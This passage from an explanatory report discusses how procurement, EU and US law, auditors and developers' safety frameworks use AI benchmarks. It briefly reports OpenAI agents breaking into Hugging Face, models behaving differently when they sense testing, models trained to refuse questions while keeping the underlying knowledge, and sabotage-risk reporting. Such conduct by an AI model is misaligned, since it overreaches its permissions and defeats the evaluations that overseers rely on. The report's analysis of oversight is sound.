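One objection, raised in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), was that the guide pays too little attention to reliability, which includes giving consistent results and coping with reworded requests. The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, in which accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 but reliability improved only slightly.

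Suppose two AI agents each complete about 70 of 100 tasks in a single run. The first always fails the same 30, so an office can give those tasks to a person. The second has a 70% chance of completing any task. If the office runs each task five times, the first agent will complete 70 tasks in all five runs, but the second will complete only about 17 in all five, because 0.7 to the fifth power is about 0.17.

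The Princeton researchers therefore want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, while the draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers call their findings preliminary and tested the models on only a limited set of benchmarks. Five runs also cost roughly five times as much as one. Still, a buyer who plans to let a system act without supervision has good reason to take their point seriously.

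The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), signed by 18 organisations, focuses on what to measure. The alliance had tested whether several LLMs steered homebuyers towards different areas according to race. It concluded that evaluators can follow the draft carefully and still miss discrimination, because the draft doesn't tell them to look for it. The signatories want tests in fields such as housing and lending to compare a model's answers to identical requests from people of different groups. They also want NIST to support new benchmarks for these fields, since existing ones weren't designed to detect such differences.

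The alliance's own test also had practical problems. Staff who read the raw answers found failures that the automated scoring had missed. The alliance also used another AI model to grade answers, and it warns that a test stops working if the developer of the grading model withdraws that model. An agency that writes such a test into a three-year contract would need a backup grader and have to check that the two graders give similar scores.

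Following both comments would make testing more informative and more expensive. A large department could probably manage the added expense, but a small office with no technical staff might skip the guide altogether. That is one reason for NIST to separate a basic version from a fuller one for high-risk uses. The housing alliance proposed similar tiers.

#### NIST's private data and the military's test software

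In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the programme would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

Keeping the test data private will be harder for LLMs than for face recognition software, which NIST can run on its own computers. Many leading LLMs run only on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so a tester has to send the questions there. Unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions, each run can make the test less secret.

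The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, wants to own the tools it uses to test AI. With the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, it asked companies to propose a test harness, which is software that gives a model its tasks, records what it does and scores the results. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports that the project, called Mystic Depot, also includes methods for writing benchmarks at every classification level up to top secret. The benchmarks should be hard to game and show whether people and machines do better together than either does alone. Proposals were due by 24 March 2026, and the notice shows only what the military wanted.

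The request addresses a weakness described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. The memo argues that the department had no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI and relied on vendor-led pilot projects. It recommends testing products before awarding a contract and teaching procurement officers how to use the results. Mystic Depot could supply the tests, but it would not by itself require anyone to run them before an award.

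#### DualChem

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and CAISSI, is further along than Mystic Depot. Scale and the government announced their research partnership in February 2025, and Scale released the benchmark on 28 October 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale kept the questions private.

Scale had expected models to answer more readily when a question offered large benefits and little risk, and to refuse more often when the benefits were small and the risk was high, but it found no such pattern. This finding is useful to an agency judging a model's safeguards, because a refusal rate alone does not show whether the model refuses the right questions.

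FedScoop describes DualChem as a tool for assessing risk and mentions no purchase that depends on it. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government would have to analyse the results and make any policy decisions. He also said Scale could build similar tests for any other field the government cares about, so the company may benefit if governments accept its argument that they need their own tests.

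GSA finalized its clause about eight months after the first draft, which Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) dates to January 2026. Scale and CAISSI took much longer to go from announcing their partnership to releasing one benchmark in one field. For a while at least, agencies may have broad rights to test products but few suitable tests to run.

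### A European contract and a private certificate

Public buyers in the EU can use voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which experts working with the European Commission published in 2023 and updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. The supplier promises an appropriate level of accuracy, and the two parties describe in an annex what that level is and how to measure it.

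Like the GSA clause, the European clauses do not name a public benchmark. But a supplier that signs a completed European annex knows the measure and the target in advance, whereas GSA's March draft let the government choose its test later and keep it secret. The European approach is fairer to vendors and easier to enforce in court, but it requires a buyer who can fill in the annex. The US city that asked vendors for R-squared without knowing what value was good enough would have struggled to set a target, and a vendor might end up suggesting the number itself.

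Corporate buyers often ask for a certificate instead. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certified company has to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their possible effects on people, monitor them and correct problems. An outside auditor checks that it does so. Certified companies include Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, and Microsoft includes the certificate in its requirements for some suppliers of AI systems.

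A purchasing officer can check an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in minutes without knowing anything about machine learning, and the certificate does not go out of date whenever a new model saturates a test. But the standard is procedural and sets no minimum score, so one certified vendor's model might answer 90% of a buyer's questions correctly and another's only 60%. The certificate may also cover only some of a company's products.

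Many firms obtained ISO 9000 certificates without changing how they worked. It is unclear whether the same is happening with ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer can reduce the risk by asking for evidence of what the company's procedures produced, such as the last problem the company found in its product and what it did about it.

### A tender with a cut-off of 80%

A buyer can choose a suitable test and still use the results badly. Suppose a city wants a model to answer residents' questions about local services. Its tender excludes any model that answers fewer than 80% of 300 test questions correctly. Model A gets 246 right, or 82%, and costs €110,000. Model B gets 237 right, or 79%, and costs €100,000. The city has to reject B, which fell three answers short.

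If the 300 questions are a random sample of what residents might ask, each score has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. This is about 2.2 points for A and 2.4 for B. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 2.4²), or about 3.2 points.

The gap between the models is 3 points, less than one standard error. A 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 3 points in B's favour to 9 points in A's. The cut-off therefore separates the two bids even though their scores do not reliably show which model is better.

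Assuming independence is cautious, because both models would normally answer the same questions, and comparing them question by question is more precise. Suppose only A is right on 21 questions, only B is right on 12, and both are right or both wrong on the rest. The standard error of the difference then falls to about 1.9 points. A 3-point gap is still too small to rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

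One of two equally good models can also pass while the other fails. The chance of this is about 47% if both would answer 80.5% of all possible questions correctly. A longer test would help, but the city would need about 1,340 questions to reduce the 95% margin of error on the gap between two models' scores to 3 points, again treating the samples as independent.

The city could instead decide who should bear the uncertainty. It could require bidders to show with 95% confidence that their true accuracy is at least 80%. A model would then need to score about 84%, and both A and B would fail. Or the city could exclude only models that are clearly below 80%, and both would pass. The first rule makes sense if wrong answers could do serious harm, and the second if the city mainly wants to keep enough bidders.

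#### The same scores as an award criterion

Suppose the city drops the cut-off and awards up to 30 points for accuracy and up to 70 for price. A bid earns 30 times its share of correct answers, plus 70 times the lowest price divided by its own price.

| | Accuracy points | Price points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (82%, €110,000) | 24.6 | 63.6 | 88.2 |
| Model B (79%, €100,000) | 23.7 | 70.0 | 93.7 |

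Model B now wins. The difference in accuracy is worth only 0.9 points, so A would beat B only if it cost less than about €101,300. Chance can still decide the result if the prices are that close, but a few lucky answers can no longer make up for a price difference of €10,000.

One weakness of an award criterion is that a low price can make up for poor answers. If a third company bid €87,000 with a model that got half the questions wrong, it would win with 85 points. It would narrowly beat B, which would lose price points because it was no longer the cheapest.

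The city could prevent this by adding a cut-off well below the scores of the serious bids, such as 70%. A model with a true accuracy of 79% would almost never score that low on 300 questions, and the third model would have almost no chance of passing. The city could decide whether 70% is the right cut-off by testing the staff who answer residents now on the same questions.

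## Laws and official standards: how regulators refer to AI tests

Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have mostly avoided naming AI benchmarks. They use general terms such as "appropriate" accuracy, and a standards committee, an auditor or the developer then chooses the tests. A city can write a cut-off into a tender because it knows what it is buying, but a legislature has to write one rule for products as different as hiring software and medical devices, and it cannot revise that rule every few months.

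### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that high-risk systems include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. General-purpose models, such as the LLMs behind chatbots, can perform many tasks.

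Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figure. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This duty is weak, because the Commission could fulfil it by funding research into tests that no company ever has to use. Article 15(3) has a more direct effect, because it requires providers to state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Two vendors may still choose different measures.

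Article 40 of the EU AI Act could give a test legal force even if the Act doesn't name it. If a harmonised standard specified how to measure the accuracy of hiring software, any product that complied with it would be presumed to conform to the Act's accuracy requirements.

Providers of some biometric systems have a stronger incentive to use harmonised standards. Under Article 43, they may assess their own systems if they fully apply the relevant standards, but must otherwise pay an outside body to do so. Providers of most other systems for sensitive uses can assess their own systems whether or not they apply the standards.

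#### A number for computing power

The Act's one precise number is a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which under Article 51 depends mainly on whether a model has high-impact capabilities. Regulators may use benchmarks to judge this, but the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

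A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

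A developer can calculate this figure before training ends, and the result does not depend on the choice of prompts or answer key. But it measures the computing power used to train a model rather than what the model can do, and a better training method can produce a more capable model with less computing power. The Act therefore lets the provider of a model above the threshold argue that, as an exception, the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

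Annex XIII lists seven criteria, only one of which covers benchmarks and other evaluations of capability. Others include the model's size, training data and number of users. The annex sets no weights or minimum score, so the Commission could designate a model with mediocre scores because millions of people use it.

Article 55 requires providers of models in this category to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This wording saves the legislature from updating a list of tests. However, specialists may disagree about which tests are state of the art, and a provider cannot be certain in advance that the Commission will accept its choice. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

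### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to Article 55. Signing is voluntary. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can use the Code to show that they comply, and those that do not sign must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

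That chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must run evaluations that are at least state of the art. The Code mentions benchmarks as one possible method, alongside adversarial testing, human uplift studies and simulations, but does not name any specific benchmarks. Signatories must also include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, which a fixed set of questions is badly suited to finding.

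Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as NAAIMES notes. Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot help an amateur make a nerve agent. The result lacks internal validity if the model scored badly only because the test software cut off its answers. It lacks external validity if the questions do not resemble the problems an amateur would face, and it is not reproducible if another team that repeats the test gets a different result.

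Developers must also try to draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as a realistic misuser could. For most models, they must use qualified independent evaluators. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception accounts for the scarcity of evaluators, but developers could abuse it because they decide whether a candidate is qualified.

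Even a good test has no effect unless someone at the company has to act on the result. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a commitment in the Code that addresses this problem. Providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. In principle, a regulator could then ask a named manager how they responded to a bad score. But the Code lets providers set their own levels of acceptable risk, so two companies could make different decisions based on the same score and both comply.

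### From request to Official Journal

The Commission relies on formal standards for high-risk systems. In May 2023, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, to write standards on ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness and quality management. Their joint committee on AI, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, took on the work.

Experts in the committee's working groups write a draft, and national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, comment and vote on it. If the draft passes, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then reviews it and cites it in the Official Journal.

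The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. That deadline was ambitious, partly because the Commission made its request more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the committee began work without the Act's final text. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let drafts skip the last formal vote if they had already passed the earlier one.

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October 2026, about 41 months after the request, the Commission announced the first citation, of the quality management standard EN 18286:2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who implement the standard gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system.

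The standard does not provide a presumption that a system is accurate. It was the first standard the Commission cited, so none on accuracy or robustness had been cited by the date of the announcement. A maker of hiring software can therefore follow an official standard for its procedures but still has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means.

One likely reason a procedural standard came first is that companies that make very different products can all agree to document their tests and correct their mistakes, much as very different firms could all adopt ISO 9000. They would find it harder to agree on one measure of accuracy for both software that ranks job applicants and software that checks passports. The committee also had existing quality management standards to work from, which may be the simpler explanation.

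#### How late standards moved the law

High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500, the reasons given in the regulation's recitals are that harmonised standards and national enforcement authorities were both late.

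Pressure for delay came from companies as well as from the late standards. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Providers may comply without a harmonised standard, but doing so is riskier, especially for a small company that cannot afford lawyers to argue about the meaning of "appropriate".

In November 2025, the Commission proposed starting the duties soon after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which removed an incentive for companies represented on the standards committees to work slowly and so postpone their own legal duties. The duties will therefore apply even if the accuracy standard is unfinished. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards do not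 arrive or are inadequate.

The delay will affect some products long after 2027. A high-risk system that goes on sale before the new date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without ever meeting the accuracy requirement. Stricter rules apply to systems for public authorities.

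#### Who writes the standards

National standards bodies vote on JTC 21's drafts, but the people who write them come largely from industry. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that just over half of the roughly 140 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies, and that far fewer came from civil society groups. European consumer and trade union organisations may take part but do not vote.

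Critics object that the committee is making political decisions. For example, a standard on bias has to set an acceptable difference between the error rates for men and women, which is partly a question about rights. Attending meetings for several years without pay is also much easier for an employee of a large technology company than for somebody from a small charity.

Industry's defenders can reply that companies know how the systems work, and that a standard written without them might be impossible to apply. The earlier comparison of two ISO 9000 divisions offers some support, since the standard changed daily work more where the employees who had to follow the rules had helped write them. But those employees were writing procedures for their own division, while companies on JTC 21 help decide how much protection other people receive.

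A count of employers does not show whose views prevailed in the committee, and outsiders have trouble finding out. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, called for more openness about how AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Access to the finished standards is also limited, because standards bodies traditionally sell them. In a case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

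### The American route through auditors

American states have given less of this work to standards committees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but it does not specify which ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving the government ways to check their claims. It adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and in Illinois (SB 315).

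In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors in general.

#### SB 813: auditors propose the tests

An earlier version of the bill would have had a new state commission publish both minimum standards and more advanced safety standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the state-written standards. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, welcomed the change but still thought the law premature.

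Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor applying for the credential must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. California's Government Operations Agency decides whether the auditor qualifies. A benchmark could gain official standing without any legislator or agency choosing it for all auditors, and two accredited auditors could use different tests for the same risk.

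No company has to hire one of these auditors, but a clause on lawsuits gives companies an incentive to. If someone claims that a company's AI caused harm, the company's having had an audit in line with the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim. Mondaq says the clause's exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour.

The legal protection from an audit may be too vague to change many decisions. Suppose a company faces a 1% chance each year of losing a $100 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $1 million. An audit that reduced that chance by a tenth would save the company $100,000 on average. A $400,000 audit would have to reduce the chance by at least 40% to be worth buying for legal protection alone.

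An audit could also hurt the company if it found a serious danger and the company released the model anyway, because an injured person's lawyer would want to show the jury the report. A cautious company might therefore commission an audit only when it expected to pass. Customers, insurers and investors could give it other reasons to get one.

#### AB 1405: a register of auditors

From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit in California must first register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A laboratory that only runs a benchmark to help a customer choose a model would apparently not have to register.

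Auditors must describe their procedures and refer to applicable standards, such as those from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. Their reports must include the results, the limits of the audit, and remedies for any deficiencies. The law makes it easier to see who did an audit and how, but does not make two audits comparable.

Governor Gavin Newsom brought the timetable forward in an executive order on 18 September. Mondaq reports that the agency must publish the criteria for SB 813's credential by 1 May 2027, eight months before the law's deadline, and open the register during 2027.

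#### The November advice

The same order convened four outside experts, who advised on a report that the state released in November 2026. Its proposals would reverse much of the compromise behind SB 813. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

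UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal under which licensed auditors would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. State officials could order the immediate shutdown of a model that posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Under this system, a test result could be decisive even if the developer disagreed with it.

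The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) says the 85-page plan is meant to ensure that auditors assess risks accurately rather than produce "regulatory theater", a problem close to what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. But the recommendations have no legal force, and Newsom is about to leave office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the Legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Becerra's statement, as quoted there, does not mention mandatory testing.

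#### Legal credit for following a framework

A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing. A company also has a defence if it finds the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's guidance on managing the risks of generative AI.

The guidance is part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which groups a company's tasks under the headings "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no minimum scores. The Texas defence therefore gives companies a reason to look for problems but does not require a good product. It also applies only to enforcement of that law, not to lawsuits in general.

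### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Both the EU's Code and California's laws depend on outside evaluators, whom the developers usually hire. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

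Evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than money. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models. The investigators also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR would have struggled to do the work without OpenAI's help, though this does not show that it softened its findings.

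SB 813 allows a company to pay its auditor at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing their own earlier work or negotiating for a job with a client during an audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators dropped that rule.

These safeguards address bribery better than they address shopping around for a favourable auditor. Suppose a model's safety is doubtful, and each of five honest auditors has an independent 30% chance of approving it. Without lying or tying payment to a result, a company could consult all five privately and publish the most favourable report. This would raise its chance of approval from 30% with one randomly chosen auditor to about 83%, because the probability that all five reject the model is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

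Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation to accredit evaluators and handle their funding. California's November report suggests the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would prevent the kind of shopping in the example.

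There is good evidence from pollution auditing that such changes can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of factories, paid them from a central pool and had some readings checked again. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories in this group reduced their pollution.

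The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assigning auditors would achieve by itself. Pollution is also easier to recheck, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. If two AI auditors disagree about whether a model could help an amateur build a weapon, there may be no agreed measurement to settle it.

More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in 2026 proposing other protections. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and they want companies to give several groups the same access their own safety staff have. Publishing methods and results would also help, because other evaluators could then criticise careless work. But developers will sometimes have sound reasons to keep details secret, particularly in tests involving weapons.

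Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes a state-run alternative to paid auditors, a programme at Binghamton University with more than 80 scientists and access to publicly supported computing power. Developers do not choose these testers, but the programme can study only what companies make public, so it cannot examine a model before release. Paid auditors may get better access because companies have some control over them.

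Independent assessment would not solve every problem. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. Both could be right, since a legal duty may force a reluctant company to run some tests but give a conscientious one less reason to do more than the law requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

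### An international guide for evaluators

An independent auditor also needs to know how to run a test. The guide that NAAIMES released in July 2026 has no legal force, but an auditor could cite it when applying for California's credential, and a regulator could use it to judge whether an evaluation was done competently.

The guide says evaluators should first define what they want to measure, then survey the available benchmarks, inspect individual questions where possible and record why the chosen benchmark fits. It warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a computer can easily score. If they use an AI model as the grader, they should compare its grades with human ones on a representative sample.

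Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to bring out a model's full ability. A common mistake is to do this with the same questions used for the final score, which can overestimate the model because the chosen settings may just happen to suit those questions. To avoid this, the guide suggests using two to five questions for initial exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score.

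This makes scores less precise. With a 500-question benchmark, an evaluator who holds back 25% for the final score will report a result from 125 questions. For a model that gets 80% right, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the full set. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. A law that set a pass mark would have to account for this, because evaluators who hold questions back could end up with less precise scores than those who don't.

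The guide also warns that a model may behave differently when its input suggests somebody is testing it. This can happen even if the model's output never mentions the test. Companies that host models can also cause errors, for instance by running a compressed version that performs worse. Evaluators should therefore keep full records, including the model's version, host and settings, so that others can investigate a surprising score.

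NAAIMES does not settle which steps a small evaluator with limited resources should drop first, or whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. The guide also does not cover agents, human uplift studies or how to interpret results. These are among the subjects that matter most for the risks in the EU's Code, so an auditor who followed the guide perfectly would still need other methods.

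### Whether a law should name a benchmark

Virginia's law on police face recognition is more specific, setting a 98% cut-off in NIST's tests. Vendors know the target before they apply, and rejected vendors can check the published figures. Such a rule is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone and gives regulators less room to favour a particular company.

A named test would also make general-purpose models easier to compare. Companies now choose which results to report. If every developer covered by the law had to report the same test with the same settings, buyers and researchers could compare the results. Other developers might then report theirs too because the comparison had become useful, as in the earlier example of network effects.

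The main argument against naming a benchmark in law is that benchmarks can become outdated faster than laws and standards are written. FrontierMath's hardest problems went from mostly unsolved to saturated in about 14 months. The Digital Omnibus, which lawmakers treated as urgent, took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, and the first harmonised standard took more than three years. Even if a legislature chose a suitable benchmark, every leading model might well pass it before the law took effect.

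Legal consequences would also give developers more reason to train for the test or, if it measured dangerous capabilities, to teach a model to refuse the questions without removing the underlying knowledge. The benchmark's owner would gain power over the whole industry, including the power to change the questions or charge for access. Specialists may also lack a good enough test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

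Lawmakers can choose between several ways of referring to a test, which differ mainly in who can update it.

| What the law refers to | Example | Who can update the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general quality | "State of the art" evaluation in the AI Act | Developers and evaluators, as practice improves | A company cannot be sure in advance what is enough |
| A dated standard | EN 18286:2026, on quality management | The standards committee, after which the Commission must cite the new edition | Updates are slow |
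| The latest version of a document | NIST's guidance in the Texas law | NIST | An agency can change a law's effect without a vote |
| A testing programme | NIST's face recognition results in the Virginia law | NIST | The law stops working if the programme ends |
| A fixed set of questions | None of the laws described here | The legislature | The questions go out of date |

Naming a testing programme in a law seems best for narrow tasks with clear right answers, such as matching faces or reading licence plates. The tester can replace old questions and keep new ones private, while the legislature decides how many errors the public should tolerate. The law should specify what happens if the programme closes.

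The case is much weaker for tests of whether a general-purpose model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon. No single score captures those risks, and a fixed pass mark might falsely reassure people. A legislature could instead require developers to run a common set of tests chosen by a public body and report the results, without treating any score as sufficient for release. The results would be comparable, but somebody would still have to decide when a model was too dangerous to release.

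## Developers' safety commitments and the tests they name

Several laws now require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but the developers still set the thresholds and choose the tests. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

A developer first describes a harm it wants to prevent, then decides how capable a model would have to be to make that harm much more likely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon and use it. Anthropic calls this level CB-1 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

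Measuring this directly would require asking volunteers to build a weapon, so evaluators use proxies, which are safer tasks that draw on some of the same knowledge. One is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists it among the CB-1 tests.

Next, the company has to decide which results count as a warning. It could fix a score in advance, such as the average for human experts, or rely on its staff's judgement of all the evidence. It also has to decide how to respond to a warning. For CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3, which include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security measures against theft of the model.

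Anthropic's original policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or raise needless alarms. It also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. The current policy does not specify which evaluations Anthropic will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic now does roughly what most legislators do, putting general requirements in the policy and naming tests in documents that are easier to change.

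### Why a high score settles little

A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory problems is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, but one that answers them well may still fail to help an amateur, who also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Most proxy tests can therefore help rule out a dangerous capability but not confirm it, and they can no longer rule it out once models score well, which can happen quickly. According to the 2025 paper introducing the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the test.

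Once models pass the tests named in a safety commitment, the developer can assume that the models have reached the threshold and add safeguards, look for a harder test, rely on judgement, or rewrite the threshold. Anthropic has done all of these. In May 2025, for example, it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

A developer can also discount a result because it judges the test too weak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which a version of the model with reduced safety training ran a simulated influence campaign. The model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. That is a reasonable view of a test meant to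 rule out a risk, but it leaves the company without a measurement of the risk until it builds a better test.

#### Measuring the automation of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to test. A model crosses it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, together they produce a ninefold gain, so two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

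Even an accurate measure of progress would not reveal its cause. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the rate, but the trend looks unchanged. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that this case does not cross the threshold, which it intends to mark the start of rapid self-improvement.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached the earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models instead of relying only on those assessments. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the autonomy tests are fully saturated and that the company is "going on vibes", and says he sees no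 sign of a fix.

### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's entries in the table follow the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's entries combine the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* with the list of risks in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which applied the framework's previous version.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
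|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | A separate threshold for each risk | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
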